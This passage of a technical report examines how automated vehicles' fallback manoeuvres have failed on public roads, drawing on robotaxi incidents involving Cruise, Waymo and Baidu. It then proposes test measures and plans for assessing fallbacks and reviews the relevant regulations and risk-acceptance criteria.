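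Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes of an MRM in two sessions with up to eight experts, asking at each step what could still work. Many of the resulting sequences ended with the car briefly returning to traffic to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The EU regulation describes a crawl at 6 km/h and a full return once the cause has gone, but not a brief return to reduce risk. Under the regulation, the manufacturer's operating manual sets the procedure after an MRM. Neither the regulation nor the ISO standard specifies whether a car that has lost its backup power supply but otherwise drives normally may continue to the next exit, at what speed, or who is responsible if it fails on the way.

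## How fallbacks have failed on public roads

Most of the public evidence on failed fallbacks comes from robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver. In some cases the car braked when it should have kept driving. In others it chose the wrong fallback, stopped in a bad place, or could not start moving again. A single car can make several of these errors within seconds.

### Braking with someone close behind

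In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, after three rear-end collisions. Each time, a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. According to Smart Cities Dive, all three cars had a safety driver at the wheel, and the investigation also covered cars that had become immobile on the road.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers all 1,194 cars in the company's US fleet and lists three causes of the defect. The software could wrongly predict where the vehicle behind was going, the sensors could lose precision when that vehicle came very close, or the car could react to a supposed danger ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related to the defect.

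Braking is especially risky when the vehicle behind is closing in. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 km/h and a car comes up behind it at 50 km/h. If the robotaxi holds its speed, the car's driver, who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3.41 m/s², needs a gap of about 13 m to avoid a collision. If the robotaxi brakes to a stop at the same rate, the driver needs 39 m.

The error in these cases was the decision to intervene at all. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. That may be true, but the agency was concerned about braking when someone was close behind, and an average over all driving does not measure that. Software updates have not ended the problem across the industry. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some passengers still experience sudden stops.

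### San Francisco, October 2023: moving after a collision

The best-documented failure began at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A pedestrian crossing against the signal paused in front of a human-driven Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with the California Public Utilities Commission that includes an account by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table gives times relative to when the Cruise car hit her.

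| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; braking now would still avoid her |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a wheel fault and orders a stop |
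| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 m (20 feet) further on |

The car intervened half a second too late to avoid the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticizes the car's software for never accounting for a possible collision between her and the Nissan. The car had tracked her for over half a minute and had data on both their paths.

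The choice of fallback made the pedestrian's situation worse. After a collision, the software could order the car to make an emergency stop and stay where it was, or to pull over to the edge of the road. It chose based on what the car had hit, where the car was struck and how severe the impact seemed. Because it had the pedestrian's position wrong, it classified a frontal collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

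The car was already in the outermost lane, so the order should not have required any movement. However, its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software wrongly determined that the car still had to find a proper stopping place. Without either one of these errors, the car would probably have stayed still, but it dragged the pedestrian at up to 12 km/h.

The car then stopped for an unrelated reason. With the pedestrian trapped underneath, one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the software registered this as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

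Exponent found no hardware or software fault that caused the crash. Cruise graded faults in five "degraded states". The mildest was a minor defect that allowed the car to finish its shift, and the most severe was a total loss of the main driving system, which required a quick stop in the lane. The grades measure how well the car can still drive, so they cannot show that a working car must stay still when a person is underneath it.

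Koopman argues that the car should have had to get permission from a remote operator before moving again, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit and had then vanished from its data. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting for them would have blocked one lane for a short time, which is far less harmful than driving over someone.

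In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise accepts that the car should have remained stationary. The recall applies to 950 copies of the driving software, and the report describes an update that would have kept the car in place. The recall addresses only the cars' behavior after a collision. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians.

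### San Francisco, December 2025: waiting for confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped. In a statement that Smith quotes, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

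A backlog can grow quickly even if the surge is modest. For example, 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, 150 cars will be waiting after 15 minutes, and the next car to need help will wait nearly four minutes. Cars stopped in junctions also slow the traffic around them, which may lead to more requests.

Smith criticizes where the cars waited. They appeared to stop in junctions and active lanes, and some robotaxis blocked others. Under his proposed standard, a system that pauses in such places when a human driver would not is arguably level 3 rather than level 4. He also suspects that the industry is poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which would make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Dark traffic signals are unusual but foreseeable, and a year earlier a federal advisory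 committee had recommended planning for such emergencies.

The two accounts are compatible. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but weak evidence about how well the fallback works, because a car that crosses without difficulty doesn't need it. The statement does not include how many cars waited or for how long.

The Waymo cars still needed a fallback while they waited for a response to their confirmation requests. A car that requests confirmation well before a junction could wait at the kerb, then take another route if no response arrives within a time limit. The Waymo cars seem to have requested confirmation too often and waited in the wrong places.

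### Wuhan, March 2026: a hundred stops in one evening

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 cars stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

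Police reported no injuries in the Wuhan outage, but there were collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours inside their cars, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but getting out meant stepping into fast traffic.

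The cause is still not officially known. Police spoke only of a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang interviewed, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers and that the driving software itself had not failed. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the technology section of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), stated as fact that the cars had lost their connection and that this triggered a minimal risk strategy that made them stop where they were. The article names no source.

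Later reports do not establish the cause. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had published it by late July, after an industry-wide safety review. In September, when cars were again taking passengers in some Wuhan suburbs, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not explained the failure or what it had changed. A lost connection is the most likely cause, based on an expert's inference and on passengers being told of a network problem.

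If that is right, the main error was the choice of fallback. A car that loses its connection can still have working sensors, brakes and steering. One passenger told Wang that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, which suggests it could drive all along. Zhu thinks the cars should have pulled over to the roadside on their own.

China may soon require driving systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with their own onboard equipment. According to Phoenix, a compulsory national standard containing this rule was finished in draft on 16 June 2026. Brettin and colleagues proposed a similar rule for remote driving.

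Recovery also failed. The screen in one car showed that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. In the car on the ring road, the first automated explanation arrived after about half an hour, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

### When a whole fleet stops

A similar failure preceded Wuhan in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach district, according to a court filing that Tandon and colleagues cite. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) blames dependence on centralised cloud systems, which expose every connected car to the same failure.

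A fallback that is tolerable for one car can be much worse when many cars use it at once. Suppose ten recovery crews each need 20 minutes to reach and clear a car. A single stranded car waits 20 minutes, but if 100 cars stop together, the last ones wait 200 minutes and the average wait is 110. In the earlier formula R = M + w·T, the standing risk w·T is then 5.5 times the single car's for the average car, and 550 times for all 100 cars combined. This assumes that the crews can get through, but the stopped cars may block their way.

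An onboard arbiter normally has no information about how many other cars are stopping. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which failures could affect the whole fleet and give those failures a fallback that clears the road without outside help. Smith points out that when robotaxis block one another, somebody has to move them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

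### Emergency crews and passengers

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 incidents from news reports, city documents and a California legislative hearing, and classified them by which parts of the driving system fell short: perception (what the vehicle detects), planning (what it decides to do) or control (how it carries out the decision). They gave most incidents two labels. Control appears in seven, planning in six and perception in five.

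These counts don't reliably show which part fails most. Five of the incidents come from the same hearing, and one involves a delivery robot. Four involve vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still, although the table is headed as a list of stopping incidents. One of these vehicles drove away from police officers during a traffic stop.

The classification also hides which decision went wrong. It lists the Cruise dragging under perception and control, but in Exponent's account the software sent the wrong command and the steering and brakes carried it out correctly. Elsewhere the paper appears to attribute the added harm in that crash to a sudden stop, but according to the official timeline, the car caused it by moving again.

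The paper is more useful on how a stopped car affects other people. In March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. It blocked an ambulance heading to the scene until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand. San Francisco's transport agency has reported cars that blocked fire stations or entered emergency scenes. To move such a car, a crew may have to contact the company or go through a takeover procedure, which takes time away from the emergency. Tandon and colleagues give no evidence on whether the delay in Austin affected any patient's outcome.

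In another Austin case, several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather, as intended. Stopping was a sound decision, but they stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and police had to move them.

A stop can leave passengers with disabilities worse off than others. Tandon and colleagues point out that a wheelchair user needs a kerb with a usable ramp, and that a blind passenger may need spoken or tactile guidance to leave the car or find it again. If a car stops in the middle lane of a ring road and unlocks its doors, as happened in Wuhan, such a passenger may still be unable to leave.

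One possible remedy is to let police and firefighters direct the car with gestures. One system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, bad weather or people standing in the way could make it much less reliable at a real emergency.

### Faults and rejected actions

The table sorts the cases by trigger. Companies rarely publish which component made a decision, so the table relies on what the companies or others have reported about the cause.

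| Stop or manoeuvre | Reported trigger | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, hard braking | Wrong prediction, imprecise sensing or a misjudged risk ahead | Rejected action |
| Cruise, braking for the pedestrian | Something occupying the lane ahead | Rejected action |
| Cruise, pulling over | A collision, wrongly classified | Response to a crash |
| Cruise, final stop | Mismatched wheel rotation | Apparent fault in the car |
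| Waymo, dark signals | No confirmation for a planned crossing | Action withheld |
| Baidu, Wuhan | Probably a lost connection | Fault outside the car |
| Austin, severe weather | Conditions unsuitable for driving | Limit of permitted conditions |

None of these cars is known to have lost its steering, brakes or power beforehand. A working car usually has better options than stopping in traffic, so stopping there is harder to justify than it would be after a breakdown.

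Stops after rejected actions may also be far more common than the famous cases suggest. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown describes a study of video recordings in which the cars most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. They stopped for things such as a slightly misplaced traffic cone and another driver who was slow to enter a junction. The study cannot be used to estimate how often this happens across all driving, but it suggests that designers used stopping as a general response to uncertainty.

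### What gets reported

Public reports mostly cover visible failures. The failure of a hundred cars on a ring road made international news, but when a car gives up a lane change and continues safely, there is no public record. Waymo published successes in its count of dark signals and admitted problems in the same statement, which companies rarely do. Tandon and colleagues note that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently and in separate systems, so nobody has a complete list.

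US crash-reporting rules concern crashes, so the records may also omit failures such as a car delaying an ambulance without touching anything. Even when there is a crash, accounts of it can leave out the fallback. Cruise's first press release on the October 2023 collision did not mention that the car had moved again, because its writers did not know. By the next morning more than 100 employees had been told, but company representatives did not point it out in their first meetings with regulators. They relied on a video, which poor internet connections interrupted in several meetings. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of an intent to mislead.

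Baidu's cars had driven more than 350 million km autonomously by mid-2026, over 240 million of them with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily. Dividing the driverless distance by the 100 or so cars that halted in Wuhan gives one such stop per 2.4 million km. This rate offers little reassurance because it leaves out every unreported stop and spreads a single evening's failure over years of driving. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds. On either figure, a substantial part of the local fleet may have failed at once.

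Cruise's record has the same weakness. The October 2023 crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles (eight million km). With only one event, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one injury per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. For most of those miles, the cars never used the software that chose what to do after a collision. A company can therefore have a low crash rate and a dangerous fallback. To judge the fallback, a regulator would need to know how often the cars used it and what happened each time.

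## Testing a fallback before the vehicle is approved

A crash record is weak evidence about a fallback, so an assessor has to ask for other figures and run separate tests. The assessor may work for an approval authority, a test house or the manufacturer.

### Six measures

A manufacturer can collect these figures in simulation, on a test track and in supervised driving on public roads.

| Measure | Definition |
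|---|---|
| Fallback rate | Fallback actions per 1,000 km, listed by trigger and by type of fallback |
| Collisions after an override | All collisions from the override until the vehicle drives normally again or leaves the road, with front and rear counted separately |
| Unnecessary overrides | Share of overrides in which the proposed action would have stayed within every safety limit |
| Braking delay | Time from the first sensor reading that shows the hazard or fault until the vehicle starts to slow |
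| Time in a live lane | Minutes spent stationary in a lane open to traffic, per 1,000 km, and the longest single stop |
| Unaided recovery | Share of fallbacks after which the vehicle drives on, or leaves the traffic lanes, without help from anyone |

The collision count should include every crash, regardless of fault. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical robotaxi fleet with twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers. The company blames the driver behind each time, so its record of at-fault crashes looks perfect. Koopman and Widen want both at-fault crashes and total crashes to be lower than for human drivers.

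To identify unnecessary overrides, the assessor can replay each scene in simulation and let the car carry out the rejected action. The assessor should count an override as unnecessary only if the action stays within the safety limits. Avoiding a crash is not enough, because if an arbiter correctly rejects actions with a 2% risk of collision, about 98 out of 100 of them would still have ended without one.

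The longest braking delay matters more than the average, because a car at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 m in every tenth of a second. A high rate of unaided recovery is good only if the car was right to move. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, for example, had started moving again without help.

### What a low collision rate can hide

Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 km and have one collision. The first uses its fallback 20 times and stands in a live lane for two minutes each time, a total of 40 minutes. The second uses its fallback 2,000 times and stands in a live lane for three minutes each time, a total of 100 hours. The cars have the same collision rate per kilometre, but the second looks 100 times safer per fallback because it stops so often when there is no danger. The assessor therefore needs the fallback rate and the time in a live lane as well as both collision rates.

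In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 driving skills. They counted a skill as passed if no collision occurred. The system passed six, including responding to a vehicle that cuts in, although it over-reacted in 81% of the cut-in cases.

Liu and colleagues also ran the system on a complete simulated route. In a small roundabout, it changed its path to avoid another vehicle and then got stuck. At a junction, it stopped on a green light and blocked the traffic behind, because it predicted that a driver facing a red light would not stop. Neither stop counts as a crash. The researchers reported the roundabout fault, and the developers fixed it.

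### A test plan for an in-lane stop at 50 km/h

The tester triggers an override while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the car must stop in its lane. The test plan varies five conditions.

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Gap to the following vehicle | 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds |
| Reaction time of its driver | 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds |
| Road grip (μ) | 0.9 (dry), 0.6 (wet), 0.3 (packed snow) |
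| Bend | Straight, 200 m radius, 40 m radius |
| Sensors still working | All; none facing forwards; none facing backwards; no lane detection |

This gives 576 combinations. A car cannot take the 40 m bend at 50 km/h on packed snow, so 512 remain. The tester can simulate all 512 and repeat a selection on a track.

The driver behind the autonomous vehicle should brake at 3.41 m/s² without automatic emergency braking, as in the simulation by Brettin and colleagues. Some runs should have a truck behind instead of a car, because a truck does more damage, or a motorcycle, because its rider has less protection.

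The two-car formulas give the hardest stop that the following driver can cope with on a straight, dry road. The table shows the approximate limit in m/s².

| Gap | 1 s reaction | 1.5 s reaction | 2 s reaction | 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (7 m) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 s (14 m) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 s (21 m) | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 s (28 m) | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

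A good fallback stays below these limits if the road ahead is clear for long enough. A car that always brakes at 6 m/s² exceeds 15 of the 16 limits.

The timing of the override can change the result completely, so the tester should run the same scene many times, moving the trigger by a tenth of a second each time. In the earlier level-crossing example, the car stopped on the rails only if it began to brake within a one-second window. Triggers two seconds apart could miss that window, while triggers a tenth of a second apart would fall inside it about ten times. Other bad moments for an override include the middle of a lane change, the start of a planning cycle, and just after a faster vehicle pulls in behind.

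Track tests should not put a person in a car that might hit the test vehicle. Liu and colleagues used dummy cars and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over. For busier scenes, they drove a real car among virtual vehicles, and a following car could be virtual too. They gave the driving software the virtual vehicles' exact positions, bypassing its sensors. A tester who wants to remove a sensor would have to feed the car real or simulated sensor data instead, because otherwise the removal would have no effect.

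One run without a collision is weak evidence that a fallback is safe, because the software and the traffic can behave differently next time. Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and failed it if any run ended in a collision. A fallback that crashes in 10% of runs still has a 73% chance of passing all three. To show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a collision. That many runs are feasible for every combination in simulation, but for only a few on a track.

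### Results that fail the design

Some combinations leave no way to avoid a crash, so a collision does not always mean that the fallback is bad. Any of these results should fail it:

1. A front or rear collision occurs that the car could have prevented with another braking rate or another available fallback.
2. Part of the car crosses the edge of the lane.
3. The car comes to rest on rails or in a junction when it could have stopped before or beyond it.
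4. Braking starts later than the manufacturer assumed in its own calculations.
5. The fallback works only because it uses a sensor that should have been disabled.

These rules can exclude an entire type of fallback. Suppose a car brakes with its wheels held straight on the bend of 200 m radius. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the lane 3.5 m, it can drift only 0.85 m before leaving the lane, so it has to stop within about 18 m. That requires braking at 5.2 m/s². But if the next car is 1.5 seconds behind and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the braking limit is 3.4 m/s², so no braking rate meets both requirements. The manufacturer has to add steering to the fallback, slow the car to about 40 km/h on such bends, or keep it off them.

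Suppose instead that an obstacle is 40 m ahead and a slow-reacting driver follows half a second behind. The car must brake at 2.4 m/s² or more to stop in time, but the driver behind can safely respond to braking of at most 1.3 m/s². Stopping may be the best choice left, so the assessor should examine the seconds before the override. The design fails if the car could have kept a workable reserve plan by slowing earlier.

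### When the arbiter and the fallback share a fault

A manufacturer may underestimate how often the arbiter and the fallback fail together if it assumes that their failures are independent. If each fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations, independent failures would coincide once in a million. But if both use the same camera, and a camera fault disables both once in 10,000 situations, they fail together about 100 times more often than the manufacturer calculated.

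Or describes how such a fault can pass every check. A robot's warehouse map is out of date and doesn't show a pallet in the aisle. The planner proposes a route through that aisle, and the low-level controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. Nothing reports an error, and the robot drives towards the pallet.

The tester can recreate this in a car in at least three ways:

- Freeze the camera image for one second while a vehicle ahead brakes. The software should notice that the image is old and stop trusting it.
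- Hide the vehicle behind from the rear sensors. The fallback should treat the road behind as unknown, not as empty, and avoid braking harder than it needs to.
- Insert a false object ahead. The arbiter may reject the idle action, but the fallback should not then order the hardest stop on the evidence of one sensor that the others contradict.

The design fails the test if a single fault causes both a wrong override and a harmful fallback, and if a second source of information on the car could have exposed that fault.

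The test equipment needs the same independence. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of software that predicts the results of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that prediction and evaluation can fail together if they share data or internal representations, and that an evaluator is useful only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. A manufacturer that tests its arbiter with the arbiter's own prediction model may therefore miss errors in that model. On a track, the tester should measure positions with separate equipment. Liu and colleagues fitted the car with a precise satellite positioning receiver and sent nothing from the test system to the car.

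### When many vehicles stop at once

Testing one car at a time cannot show how a city is affected when many cars fail at once for the same reason. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss the 2023 stranding of autonomous cars in San Francisco's North Beach. Reports attributed it to a mobile network overloaded by a nearby concert, away from the street where the cars stopped.

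A fleet test can simulate the real service area at a busy hour. The tester disconnects 100 cars at once, then repeats the test with a power cut and a faulty software update. The main measures are how many cars are still stopped in traffic lanes after 5 and 15 minutes, and whether an ambulance can get through. The company should also run a drill in which its remote staff receive 100 requests at once, because simulated staff may respond faster than real staff do.

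The design should fail the test if the cars trap one another or if clearing a main road depends on recovery crews who cannot reach it. To help prevent this, Koopman and Widen suggest keeping other robotaxis off a road where one is already stuck. They argue for fixed rules like this because engineers can't calculate every effect of a stopped car on a city. By August 2023, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with its work. One was a collision with a fire truck, but robotaxis often interfere without crashing, so counting only collisions would miss much of the interference.

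### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic. According to the copy published by MarkLines, the system must handle failures without endangering its occupants or other road users, and must be able to stop if the driver does not take over. During the minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM), the system must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may exceed this for very short periods or after a severe failure.

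That limit does not protect every driver behind. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3.41 m/s² needs a gap of 25 m, or 1.8 seconds. In more than a quarter of the scenes Brettin and colleagues used, the following vehicle was closer than that. A system could therefore stay within the limit and still break the general duty not to endanger others.

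EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the same braking target for fully automated vehicles and contains the rule on stopping places described earlier. Since 2022, the European Union has allowed these vehicles in small series for specific uses, with up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, which is enough for a mass stranding. An assessor should work from the consolidated text, which includes the March 2026 amendment.

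The new UN rules come in two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. A UN forum voted for both in June 2026. The first, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to participating governments on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

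Both versions rely mainly on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafters gave more weight to the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than to fixed pass-or-fail tests.

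According to a proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the final state must be. SAE noted in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs, that manufacturers need not report conflicts with other road users during a manoeuvre that reaches the condition. An assessor who wants the tests described here will therefore have to ask for them as evidence in the safety case.

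Germany's regulation on remote driving has a similar gap. Brettin and colleagues explain that it requires a system for minimal risk manoeuvres separate from automatic emergency braking, but does not specify what this system must be able to do, so a car that simply brakes to a standstill might comply. Britain's Law Commission has recognised that a remotely driven car may be struck from behind after losing its connection, but it leaves the developer to show that the system is safe enough.

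The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that recalls usually concern one specific defect and often follow many complaints, so vehicles with a bad fallback may be on the road before a recall. NHTSA asked for views on the UN rules in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. On 31 July 2026 it also began collecting comments for new guidance on automated driving, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance is voluntary.

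California requires a state permit for automated cars. Its Vehicle Code requires the car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and no operator takes over, but does not specify where it must stop. Assembly Bill 1777, a newer state law that applies from July 2026, addresses some of the consequences by requiring driverless cars to have a voice link to the company, and the company to direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official request.

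### How much risk is acceptable

Under the simplest criterion, a vehicle is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this criterion, called a positive risk balance, a condition for approval.

The death rate is hard to measure before approval. Koopman and Widen cite a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles (119 million km), so even a large trial would record few deaths or none. Some fleets have since driven much further, but a software update can change the fallback and make the earlier miles less relevant. Death rates also have to be compared on similar roads, because the rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

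Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They would also require that the vehicle does not shift risk onto other people, especially vulnerable ones, and almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human. They say the company should follow the industry's safety standards, remove unreasonable risks from each behaviour, and address fairness and accountability.

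The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about a stop that protects passengers but endangers the driver behind. The table uses invented injury rates per 100 million km.

| Driver | In the vehicle or ahead of it | Behind it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Automated, always stops hard | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Automated, brakes to suit the traffic | 30 | 18 | 48 |

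The car that always stops hard reduces total injuries by a quarter, so it passes the net test. Koopman and Widen would reject it because injuries to people behind it rise by 75%, and those people did not choose to ride in an automated car. The third car passes both tests. A design that passes only the net test may therefore have a better alternative, which cannot be seen from its total injuries alone.

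Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the strict condition, which forbids any shift of risk, can rule out the action that would hurt the fewest people. They suggest a provisional rule that when a collision is likely, the car may try to reduce the harm but may not harm anyone who was not already going to be harmed.

This rule permits a hard stop when a van blocks the lane. If the car didn't brake, it would hit the van and stop almost at once, leaving the driver behind even less room. That driver was already in danger, and a careful human would brake too. The rule does not permit a hard stop when the car loses its radio connection on a clear road but can still steer and slow gently, because the braking itself would then put the driver behind in danger.
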